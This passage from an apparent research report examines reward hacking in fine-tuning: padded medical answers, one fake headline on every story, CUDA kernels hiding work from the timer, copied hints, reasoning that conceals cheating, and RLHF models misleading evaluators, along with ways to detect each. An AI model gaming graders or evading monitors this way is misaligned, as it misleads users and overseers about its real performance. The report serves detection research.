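OpenAI does not publish the scores of these answers, but the marking scheme suggests how padding earned points. The heparin answer loses the 0.15 for an exact match. It can still earn 0.15 for shared words and 0.35 on each of the two middle lines, if the judge finds something in it that fits them, for a total of 0.85. The extra words don't lower the score, because the only deduction is for an answer unrelated to the reference. A model with low confidence in any one answer can therefore list several and earn points for whichever comes close.

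OpenAI attributes the inflated scores to similar wording, but shared words alone could not lift an answer by 20 or 30 points, because the line for them is worth only 0.15 and a score cannot fall below zero. The judge was probably also giving credit on at least one of the 0.35 lines for something in the padding.

A reader without medical training can see that a treatment plan is not one phrase. OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the padding, or whether they saw the jump in scores or the text first. It shows the run's reward curve and advises people to inspect outputs continuously, which fits either order.

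For the repair, OpenAI wrote a longer prompt for the same judge model. It drew on padded answers from the failed run and used another model, o3, in place of medical experts to check the results. Under the new scheme, the judge puts each answer into one of six levels instead of adding up lines. An answer with the same meaning as the reference gets 1.00, one that differs by a harmless adjective gets 0.85, and one that names the wrong subtype of the right disease gets 0.45. The lowest level gets 0, and any other answer scores

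score = 0.9 × value of the level + 0.1 × similarity in wording

with a further deduction of 0.05 if a critical adjective, such as "acute" or "left", is missing. The similarity now depends on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that would turn one answer into the other, so extra words lower it.

The new prompt also has a mistake. One of its seven worked examples gives "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 against the reference "acute pancreatitis", without deducting for the missing "acute". Customers who read outputs to check a grader should also read the grader's prompt.

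On the test questions, the second grader gave the starting model an average score of 0.67 over three runs and the newly trained model 0.72. This gain of about 0.05 is far smaller than the gain from padding.

The finished model still padded some answers. Where the reference answer was "acute rheumatic fever", the model added that the fever was "due to group a streptococcal pharyngitis" and named the type of immune reaction. OpenAI acknowledges some added verbosity but considers many of the longer answers more complete.

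The new formula may explain why the padding persisted. The full answer about rheumatic fever is 99 characters long and the reference is 21, so their similarity in wording is about 0.21. If the judge puts the answer in the top level, it scores 0.92, only 0.08 less than the bare diagnosis. Padding lowers the score substantially only when the judge moves the answer down a level, and even at the second level this answer would score 0.79.

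The score of 0.85 that OpenAI prints beside this answer matches neither figure. The abandoned code grader would give exactly that score, because it gave 0.85 to any answer containing every word of the reference, however much else the answer contained. Several other printed scores also match the code grader's formula. Anyone who reads outputs next to their scores should therefore check which grader produced the scores.

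### One headline for every story

Kyle Corbitt collected about 100,000 stories from Hacker News, a site where people vote on links to technology stories, along with their titles and vote counts. He trained a model to predict the votes from a story and its title, then used it to grade a second model that wrote titles for stories it had not seen.

Corbitt told The Cognitive Revolution that he read titles as training went on. The average predicted score rose slowly at first, and the model learned real conventions of the site, such as capitalising only the first letter of a title. Then the score jumped from about 3 to about 180. When Corbitt looked at the titles again, the model was giving every story the same one, "Google lays off 75% of workforce effectively immediately".

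The grader received each story with its title, so it had the information needed to penalise a mismatch. But it was trained on real submissions, whose titles usually fit their stories, so it probably had too few examples of false titles to learn that they lose votes.

Corbitt added a second judge that compared the title with the story and gave a score of zero if the story did not support everything in the title. He says this fixed the problem and training then went smoothly, but he gives no figures.

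He also doesn't say whether he restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which could matter. If all the rollouts for a story have the same title, they all get the same score and every advantage is zero. A model that always wrote the Google headline would get zero from the second judge and have no better title to learn from.

The timing of the leap is uncertain. On the podcast, Corbitt suggested about step 100 but said he did not remember exactly. In a conference talk, *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) put it at around step 1,200 and said the layoffs in the headline were 80%. He was pointing to the reward curve as he spoke, so 1,200 is probably closer. If so, even a 1,000-step trial run would have ended while the titles were still improving.

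In the same talk, Corbitt described how a colleague tried to train a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The reward stayed low until about step 40, then rose sharply, and the engineer announced that the model had solved the game. The team then looked at what the model was doing and found that it put all 16 words into every group. These answers got a perfect score because the code grader did not check that each group had only four words. Corbitt doesn't describe the fix, but a check on group size would have caught these answers.

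In both cases, people found the exploit by reading outputs after the curve jumped. The engineer first thought the jump meant success, as a customer might after weeks of flat results.

Corbitt's earlier reading was useful too, even though it did not reveal the exploit. He knew that the titles had been varied and plausible before the leap, so he could tell that the Google headline was new and that the earlier gains were probably real.

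### Programs that only seemed faster

Exploits in code can be harder to recognise because the reader may have to understand the grader as well as the output. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that its developers trained to speed up programs for graphics processors. They used KernelBench, a benchmark with 250 such programs. The grader checked that each new program gave nearly the same results as the original, then calculated

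score = running time of the original / running time of the new program

In the developers' first version, the average speed-up reached 18 times, but 82 of the 250 programs had exploited the timer. A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once. The timer covered only the main stream, and these programs moved work to other streams, so the timer stopped before that work was done.

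The developers changed the timer so that it waits for every stream. With this and other corrections, the finished model's programs were on average 3.12 times as fast as the originals.

The developers also repeat each measurement for 30 minutes and check unusually large speed-ups on a second processor of the same type. These precautions reduce noise, but the same timing error would occur on both processors. To find the timing exploit, someone had to compare what the programs did with what the timer measured. The developers write that they found it during their initial training but don't say how.

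The developers credit outside users on GitHub with finding another exploit. Some programs returned a placeholder instead of a result and did the real calculation only when the grader checked the answer, after the timer had stopped. The grader now rejects any output that is not an ordinary, fully stored result. The developers do not say whether the users found the exploit by reading the programs or by running them.

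The developers list two further exploits, again without saying how they noticed them. Some programs reduced the size of the task, for instance by processing fewer inputs at a time. Others stored an earlier result and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. These stored results should have failed the accuracy check, but the check allowed small differences and a few passed. The model's prompt forbids both practices, but for the timing exploit the developers concluded that instructions alone were not enough.

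Their general defence is to have a second model check the new program for cheating whenever the reward jumps. This model receives the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits, which the developers update whenever they find a new one. A customer could keep a similar database for human readers, with an example of each exploit and the grader weakness that allowed it.

*Kevin* (2025), which also used KernelBench, reports that small models often reused the original program, for example by pasting it into the answer or wrapping it in error-handling code. The grader accepted the result as correct because the original was correct.

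The *Kevin* paper explains that this happens when the task is too hard for the model. Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one task, and a copy of the original scores 1 while the others score 0. The standard advantage formula gives the copy about +3.9. If eight of the programs had scored 1, each would have had an advantage of only +1. Training therefore reinforces a lone exploit among failures very strongly. *CUDA-L1* caps the advantage at 1.5, which slows the spread of any single high-scoring trick but also of any real breakthrough.

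*Kevin* switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, which avoided the work in a less obvious way. On some tasks that required combining several operations into one faster program, the model combined the simple operations and left the slow one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch, the standard software library that the original program used. *Kevin* then gave a score of zero to any answer that called PyTorch's ready-made functions.

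They don't say how they found either form. An ordinary copy is easy to spot beside the original. The second form is harder to spot because the model had done some real work, and a reader has to know which operation was worth speeding up to realise that it was unchanged. After that, a text search for the library's functions can find the remaining cases.

### Repeated critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two answers, criticise them and choose the better one. A correct choice earned one point, plus a bonus if the critique resembled one written by a person. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, measured the resemblance.

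At first, they measured recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The model learned to make an excessive number of points, since an extra one could raise recall but never lower it. The training reward went up while results on separate benchmarks got worse. The researchers therefore chose F1, a measure that also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's:

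F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the person made two points. A critique that makes 20 points, including those two, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18, so the model no longer gains by listing as many points as it can.

Late in longer runs, the model started repeating identical critiques. Zongqi Wang and colleagues do not explain why this earned more reward, but the formula suggests a reason. They awarded the bonus only when F1 was above 0.5. If the person made two points and the model makes three, only one of which matches, F1 is 0.4 and the critique gets no bonus. If the model writes the matching point ten times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises from 1/3 to 10/12 and F1 to 0.63, which earns the bonus even though the critique contains no new information.

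The researchers fixed this by telling the judge to check for repeated arguments before measuring the resemblance. They don't say whether they first noticed the repetition in the text or in the training records, which showed that the outputs became very long and that the bonus rose while the reward for correct choices fell. A curve of the total reward could have hidden the changes in the bonus and the reward for correct choices, because one offsets the other. OpenAI's dashboard plotted each part of a combined grader separately, so a customer of a similar service could have seen the two diverge.

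### Fragments in short stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) studied short stories written by Qwen3-4B. In the standard version of their training, a judge model gave each story a single mark based on a fixed list of criteria, such as whether the plot was clear. The average mark rose almost to the maximum, but a separate judge that compared the stories with the starting model's found no consistent improvement as training went on.

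Some of the stories contained fragments that were not English. In the example the researchers print, a few stray characters replace the number of years a reporter had covered "small-town oddities." Any careful reader of an affected story would notice this. The researchers don't say how many stories were affected or who first saw the fragments.

The paper calls the fragments reward hacking but does not show that stories with fragments scored higher than those without. It also connects the fragments to a steady fall in the variety of the model's word choices. The fragments may therefore be damage the judge failed to penalize rather than an exploit it rewarded. Comparing the scores of affected and unaffected stories for the same prompt would help decide between these explanations.

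*Kevin* includes a clearer example of damage. The model's reasoning had always begun with "Okay,", but after 40 steps it sometimes began with "Okay Amigos" or "Okay Holy crap". The share of odd openings started to rise around step 48, and repetitive nonsense appeared about 15 steps later. The developers delayed the nonsense until step 100 without changing the grader, by changing how the training algorithm handled length and limiting the size of each update. When a customer finds strange text, it therefore helps to check whether the text earns reward before rewriting the grader. A customer could not have seen these openings on a service that hides the model's reasoning.

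Motwani and colleagues changed their grader to compare stories for the same prompt in pairs, one criterion at a time, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. On one fiction benchmark, the resulting model beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, while the model trained on single marks did so in 57.5%. In 70.5% of comparisons, three professional annotators also preferred the new model's stories to the starting model's.

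The new model repeated phrases less often, but the researchers do not report how often fragments appeared in its stories. A customer using hosted fine-tuning could copy the pairwise method only if the grader receives several outputs for the same prompt at once.

### Goblins after release

The most detailed account of such a discovery is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It reports that OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a habit no one caught until the model was in public use. The cause was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style ChatGPT users could choose, in OpenAI's own training rather than a customer's job. OpenAI says that no falling test result or spike in a training curve pointed to the problem.

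After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

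The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

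The habit also spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. A customer who finds an exploit in one kind of question should therefore look for it in other kinds, even if the grader doesn't reward it there.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins again when they tested the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them.

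A search of GPT-5.5's training data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word count could find these words, but separating the tics from legitimate mentions required checking how the model used each word.

### What made these exploits readable

The cases differ most in how much a reader needs to see before the problem becomes clear.

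| Exploit | Hosted job? | How people first noticed it | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded medical answers | Yes | Unclear | One answer and the prompt |
| Google headline | Apparently not | Reading after a jump in the curve | One title and its story, or several titles |
| All 16 words in every group | Apparently not | Reading after a jump in the curve | One answer and the rules |
| Work hidden from the timer | No | Unclear | One program and the timer's code |
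| Placeholder results | No | Users on GitHub | One program and the grader's code |
| Copied programs | No | Unclear | One program and the original |
| Repeated critiques | No | Unclear | One critique |
| Fragments in stories | No | Unclear | One affected story |
| Goblins | No | Users' complaints and a researcher's own experience | Many outputs |

A reader can spot most of these exploits in a single output if they also have the material needed to judge it. The Google headline looks like a good title until someone reads the story, and the padded answer about heparin could pass for thorough advice to a reader who hasn't seen the instruction to write one phrase. A customer who saves only outputs and scores may therefore lose the evidence that makes an exploit obvious. When a grader runs code, that evidence includes the grader itself, because a program that uses several streams doesn't look suspicious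 to someone who assumes that the timer covers them all.

The goblins were a problem because they appeared so often, so people had to see them repeatedly or count them across many conversations. One creature in one answer is harmless, and checking that answer against its prompt or a reference document would not show anything wrong. The Google headline was also repetitive, but it appeared on every story, so reading two or three titles was enough.

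Other exploits were also easier to find because they were common. About a third of the programs in *CUDA-L1* used the timing exploit, so a random sample of eight would very probably have included one. But somebody caught and chose to publish all of these exploits, so they are probably easier to see than the ones that remain undiscovered.

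## Why readers miss subtle exploits

Corbitt argues that reading a few random outputs is enough because a model uses a working trick as often as it can. When the interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution asked whether any exploit had been hard to trace or resolve, he replied, "Honestly, not really." In his experience, once the judge penalises the obvious tricks, the model eventually stops finding new ones.

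Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a gap in the grader that let a program include its own version of the function that tested it. Before training, the model tried this in only 0.09% of its answers. It learned to exploit the gap within about 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it cheated in 79% of its answers to the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. Someone reading two answers from the finished model would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing a replaced function.

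Corbitt's argument holds when an exploit is frequent, leaves a trace in the text and looks wrong to the reader. These conditions plausibly hold for his customers, most of whom train small models on narrow tasks, but any of the three can fail in other settings.

### When an exploit stays rare

How far a trick spreads depends partly on how much reward it gets. Corbitt's false headline scored so highly that ordinary titles could not match it. Under a pass-or-fail grader, however, a successful cheat scores no higher than a correct answer.

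Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the pass-or-fail case. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the check accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In their simplified model of training,

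rate of change of ln(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × (L + qD)

D measures the size of the difference between weight changes that favour accepted errors and those that favour correct responses, and is never negative. L is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also pushes the model towards accepted errors, and negative if it pushes the model away from them.

The term qD supports Corbitt, because training pushes harder towards accepted errors when there are more of them. But the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the check accepts half of the responses to about 0.02 when it accepts 98%. If a tenth of the accepted answers are still wrong at that point, the reward can do little to change that share in either direction. The standard advantage formula has a similar effect, because every advantage is zero when all the rollouts for a prompt score 1.

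In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, but improved along with reward when only a tenth were wrong. A customer with a pass-or-fail grader therefore can't assume that a rare exploit will grow until it is obvious.

An exploit can also be rare because it works on only a few prompts:

prevalence = share of prompts where the exploit works × share of answers to those prompts that use it

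Five of Copernicus's 100 validation prompts are about past incidents, so an exploit that works only on such questions can appear in at most 5% of the validation outputs. The model may use the exploit whenever it can, as Corbitt predicts, but more training will not make it common.

Models do learn to cheat selectively. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, only some of which had a loophole. The model learned to cheat when the loophole was there. They consider this mix of problems more realistic than a loophole in every problem, because training data may come from several sources. A habit can spread beyond the prompts that reward it, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, but a reader cannot rely on it spreading.

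Other exploits are slow to appear. In the planted-bias runs by Wang and colleagues, four of the six exploits took hold only after step 100. The fixed three-part layout then spread slowly, and doubling the bonus did not speed it up. It was also hard to recognise, because good answers often come in three parts. To count it, Wang and colleagues had to exclude ordinary numbered and bulleted lists of three.

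In the two runs where the model never learned the planted exploit, the researchers suspect it needed more training to discover a behaviour that was rare in those tasks. A clean final checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound, because the model might still learn to exploit the same grader in a longer run.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the probability of exploits that a model rarely produces. It trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on examples of cheating at coding problems and saved checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced only two exploits.

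The method, called importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI trained a second copy of the model to give cheating solutions, without showing it any reasoning. It then let this copy reason before answering, and the reasoning often led towards a cheat. It gave the first words of that reasoning to the original model as the start of the model's own reasoning, let the model continue, and recorded whether it cheated. The estimate is

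exploit rate = average of [cheated (1 or 0) × P(opening under the original model) / P(opening under the copy)]

Suppose the borrowed openings lead to cheating half the time, but the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the copy to write them. The estimate is then 0.5/10,000, or 0.005%.

EleutherAI checked the estimates against exploit rates it measured by brute force. The third column below shows the result of applying the detection formula to those rates.

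| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Random outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Estimate as a share of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | About 10,300 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 0.3% | About 1,000 | 0.17% |
| 15 | 0.45% | About 660 | 0.001% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 271 | 0.29% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 44 | 18% |
| 76 | 35% | 7 | 390% |

The estimates were far too low when they would have been most useful, and became roughly right only once a person could find the exploit by reading a few dozen outputs. Their trend over the first few checkpoints was more informative. It perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later passed 10% prevalence from the ten in which it did not. But this test was easy, because eight of those ten cases came from models that EleutherAI had not trained to cheat.

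Few customers could use this method. They would need the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, control over the start of its reasoning, a copy of the model to train, and examples of the exploit. The method therefore won't work if the service hides the reasoning or if nobody has thought of the exploit. EleutherAI also trained its model on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the method still needs to be tested on the kind of training that hosted services sell.

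### Outputs that look right

Some exploits leave nothing visibly wrong in an individual output. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that guess when a question has only a few possible answers. Copernicus's labels have this weakness, since a model that chose at random between yes, no and needs review would be right a third of the time. The string check would give those correct guesses full marks, and a reader who checked one against the policy would also find it correct. Comparing several answers to the same prompt is more revealing, because a guessed label may change from one answer to the next.

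In one of the loopholes that Wang, Joshi and colleagues built, the answer to a maths problem appeared in front of it, disguised as a problem number. One example, whose answer is 24, begins with "24." and asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form. The model first reached a wrong result, then switched to 24 at the end, so to a reader it seems to have caught a mistake.

The researchers exposed the copying by putting a wrong number in front of the problem, which led a model that had learned to copy to give the wrong answer. Customers can run the same kind of test on any checkpoint they can query. Copernicus could delete the passage on encryption from the policy and ask about encryption again. If the model still writes that the policy "explicitly states" that stored data is encrypted, it isn't relying on the policy for that claim. This test doesn't require access to the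 model's reasoning, but someone has to suspect the right cue before running it.

### Reasoning that leaves out the exploit

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If traces were always faithful, customers with access to them could find exploits by looking for the point where the reasoning turns to cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this by giving traces to a larger language model, asking it to flag cheating, and measuring its accuracy with F1.

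On the maths problems with the disguised answer, the monitor's F1 levelled off near 0.7, and it caught the exploit mostly by detecting logical errors in the traces. On coding problems, its F1 stayed below 0.1. The coding prompts contained a solution, with instructions not to cheat and to disclose any use of it. The model used the solution anyway and wrote reasoning that made it look like its own work.

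Another loophole shows why readers should check the answer as carefully as the reasoning. The grader accepted any negative number, so the model worked through a problem in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of the result. In one problem about arranging books on a shelf, it calculated 115,200 arrangements and answered -115,200. The monitors did badly at catching this because the reasoning was almost indistinguishable from honest work. But a person who compared the answer with the question would notice at once that a number of arrangements can't be negative.

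*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar problem in code repair, which it calls silent reward hacking. The model returns a table of stored answers that passes the visible tests, while its reasoning describes a search for the bug. The table is easy to see in the program, but a customer who read only the reasoning would be falsely reassured.

A model can exploit a checker without mentioning it in its reasoning, even when it isn't concealing anything. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental, with ordinary reasoning happening to produce code that the checker wrongly accepted. A word search therefore works worst early in training, when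 finding the exploit would save the most money.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose TRACE, a measure that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. They assume that cheating takes less effort than solving the task, so a cheating model should reach its answer early. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

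Suppose a model earns average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under this reward curve is about 0.28. A model that copies its answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.95. TRACE flags an answer if its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on the task where the monitor scored 0.7, and about 0.6 on the task where the monitor scored below 0.1. It would not work for an exploit that takes as much effort as honest work, and a real gain in skill might also let a model answer earlier. Like EleutherAI's method, it requires control over the reasoning.

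### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Readers may not see that an answer is wrong even when the evidence is in front of them. The best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human ratings, to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

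They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
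| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more outputs overall after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase.

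The programming task shows how a reader can miss the same errors as a grader. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass every test an evaluator thought of. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to follow and left evaluators more dependent on their tests. On the question-answering task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

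At these approval rates, readers need to read many more outputs to catch an exploit. If an exploit makes 10% of outputs wrong, a reader who recognizes every wrong output needs to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of catching it. A reader who approves 41% of the wrong outputs needs to read 50, and one who approves 65% needs to read 85.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the question-answering task. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the model being trained could rarely learn to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the passage at all and could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

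A rerun of the version with the general reward used a newer model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In another run with the newer model but with the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Their results cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces misleading answers, but not on the finding that evaluators approved more of this particular model's mistakes. The faults are also easy to reproduce in a hosted job. A judge that scores Copernicus's answers without seeing the policy can reward only what sounds plausible, and a reader without the policy can likewise assess only plausibility.

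Exploits can be even harder to recognize when they are rare. Like Wolfe's participants after a block with few melanomas, a reader who has just approved 40 good answers and seen their scores may be more inclined to approve the next doubtful one.

One precaution is to work out the answer before reading the model's. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this on judge models. A judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it saw the candidate answer first, even when told to reason step by step, and 1.2% when it had to produce its own answer first. The method fails when the judge's own answer is wrong, because the judge then approves the same mistake. The experiment did not involve people, but for short answers a reader can easily do the same by checking the policy and noting the right label before opening the output. This helps less if the reader lacks the knowledge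 to answer the question.

### How automated readers did

The six planted-bias runs allow a direct comparison between fixed and flexible reading, though the readers were language models. Wang and colleagues compared their two fixed monitors with several agents that chose their own checkpoints, including their own detector and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on different models. In the table, the error is the distance between the reported and reference onsets, averaged over the runs in which the reader raised an alarm.

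| Automated reader | Runs missed | Average error (steps) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 20 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 33 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 45 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 46 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 70 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 72 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 | 100 | $0.003 |

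At least one of the exploits that the fixed monitors missed was common, which suggests that light reading can miss even frequent exploits. Each call to a monitor covered a single checkpoint, so the monitor could not compare checkpoints, and neither can a person who opens only the latest one.

The fixed monitors were also inconsistent. Across repeated trials, the onsets from the monitor without scores had a standard deviation of roughly 160 steps, compared with about eight for Wang and colleagues' agent. Claude Code with Opus gave the most consistent results, but it placed the start of the fixed layout at step 121, which was 180 steps too early.

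An agent can detect an exploit at the right time and still misidentify it. With a different Qwen model, Wang and colleagues' agent placed the start of self-praise on the health questions at step 459, one step from the reference, but described it as a formatting template. A customer who trusted that description would change how the grader treats layout and leave the reward for self-praise in place. Somebody has to read the outputs the agent cites as evidence before changing anything.

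Wang and colleagues tested these agents only on runs in which the model had learned an exploit. A detector that always raised an alarm would also have flagged every one, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise false alarms on clean runs. An agent costs only five cents per run, so a customer could run it on several jobs known to be clean and count the false alarms.

Automated readers become less reliable when their verdicts affect the reward. In the coding experiment with the replaceable test function, the researchers also used a judge model during training to flag cheating, and they penalised or discarded the flagged answers. The judge was 67% accurate on held-out examples but only about 50% accurate during training. Long answers and misleading code comments often led to wrong verdicts. In runs where cheating took hold despite these measures, the monitors' accuracy fell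 by about 16 percentage points from start to end. The researchers had too few such runs to tell whether the models had learned to evade detection. A customer can avoid this problem by keeping at least one detector out of the grader.

### Measuring what the grader cannot see

The most useful complement to reading outputs is a measure of true quality that isn't used in training. For programs, it could be a fuller set of tests, like the one Beigi and colleagues used to show that their model was getting worse. For Copernicus, it could be a set of questions whose answers staff have checked against the policy.

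Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. They imagine two situations with the same prompts, starting model and automatic check. Every accepted response is correct in the first situation, but some are wrong in the second. Training never uses the true answers, so it produces the same record of responses, scores and weights in both situations, apart from chance. Any detector that works from this record alone therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, however detailed the logging is.

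Reading can still help despite the proof, because a reader knows things that are not in the record. But the proof implies that reading helps only to the extent that the reader knows which responses are correct.

Moya and colleagues then tested how much outside information training needs. They had a small Qwen model replace a string of digits according to a set of rules, and checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

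They repeated the training with audits that showed whether accepted responses were truly correct. They then corrected the weight updates to make the audited errors less likely while changing the growth in the acceptance rate as little as possible. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% of the final responses were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of accepted responses.

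A customer cannot apply this correction on a service that controls the weight updates. Auditing a quarter of the accepted rollouts is also still a lot of work. If a job scores 500 rollouts per step and accepts 300, a quarter is 75 per step, or 37,500 over 500 steps. At 90 seconds each, a person would need more than 900 hours to audit them. Audits on this scale are realistic only when a slow but reliable program can do them.

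A much smaller audit can still measure whether true quality has risen. If p is the share of responses that the grader accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, then

share of responses that are correct and accepted = p(1 − q)

Suppose Copernicus uses a pass-or-fail grader that accepts 60% of answers at step 260 and 80% at step 500. An audit finds that 10% of the accepted answers are wrong at the earlier step and 40% at the later one. The share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 48%, although the reward has risen by a third. If the audit covers 50 accepted answers per checkpoint, the standard error of this change is about six percentage points, as large as the fall. With 200 per checkpoint, it is about three.

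The audit has to establish whether answers are correct rather than record a reader's impression. Suppose the reader approves wrong answers as often as the evaluators in the first row of the approval table, which is 41% of the time at step 260 and 65% at step 500. The reader will then find errors in only 5.9% of the accepted answers at step 260 and 14% at step 500. Copernicus would conclude from these figures that the share of correct answers had risen from 56% to 69%.

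## Reading when experts are scarce

A reader has to know the right answer to audit outputs for correctness, and the engineer who runs a fine-tuning job often doesn't. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists medical coding, legal document review and tax analysis among the main applications, and VentureBeat names an early customer in each field: Ambience Healthcare, Harvey and Accordance AI. An engineer can see that an answer about tax is too long or oddly phrased, but may not see that it applies a repealed rule. Experts who would notice are usually busy and expensive, so the customer has to decide which outputs to show them.

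### Who can detect what

| Reader | Exploits they can detect | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Padding, repetition, stray characters, the wrong format | The output and the instructions |
| Lay reader with a reference | Invented citations, contradictions of the reference, answers to a different question | The reference answer or source document |
| Expert | Near-synonyms that name the wrong thing, outdated advice, missing warnings | The full prompt and time to check |

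OpenAI's medical example covers all three levels, starting with the padded answers, which anyone could spot.

At the second level, the reader needs the reference answer. The prompt for OpenAI's revised grader lists "left" as an example of a harmless difference in wording, and later lists it as critical. A judge that followed this prompt literally could score "right hemicolectomy", the removal of the right half of the colon, at about 0.79 when the reference answer is "left hemicolectomy". A reader with no medical training would notice the wrong side by comparing the two answers.

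For one question in OpenAI's guide, the model answered "acute rheumatic fever" and the reference was "postinfectious glomerulonephritis". Both conditions can follow a streptococcal infection. A lay reader can see that the answers differ, but only someone with medical knowledge can tell which diagnosis fits the patient's description. If a judge gave full credit for any complication of the same infection, a model could exploit this for a long time before an engineer noticed.

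### An exploit or a faulty reference answer

OpenAI chose to trust the reference answers it took from a public dataset, although it calls checking them critical in its guide. After training, o3 and the fine-tuned model sometimes scored zero on the same questions. OpenAI treats this as a warning that the references may be wrong, and advises customers to have an expert relabel the doubtful questions before paying for more training.

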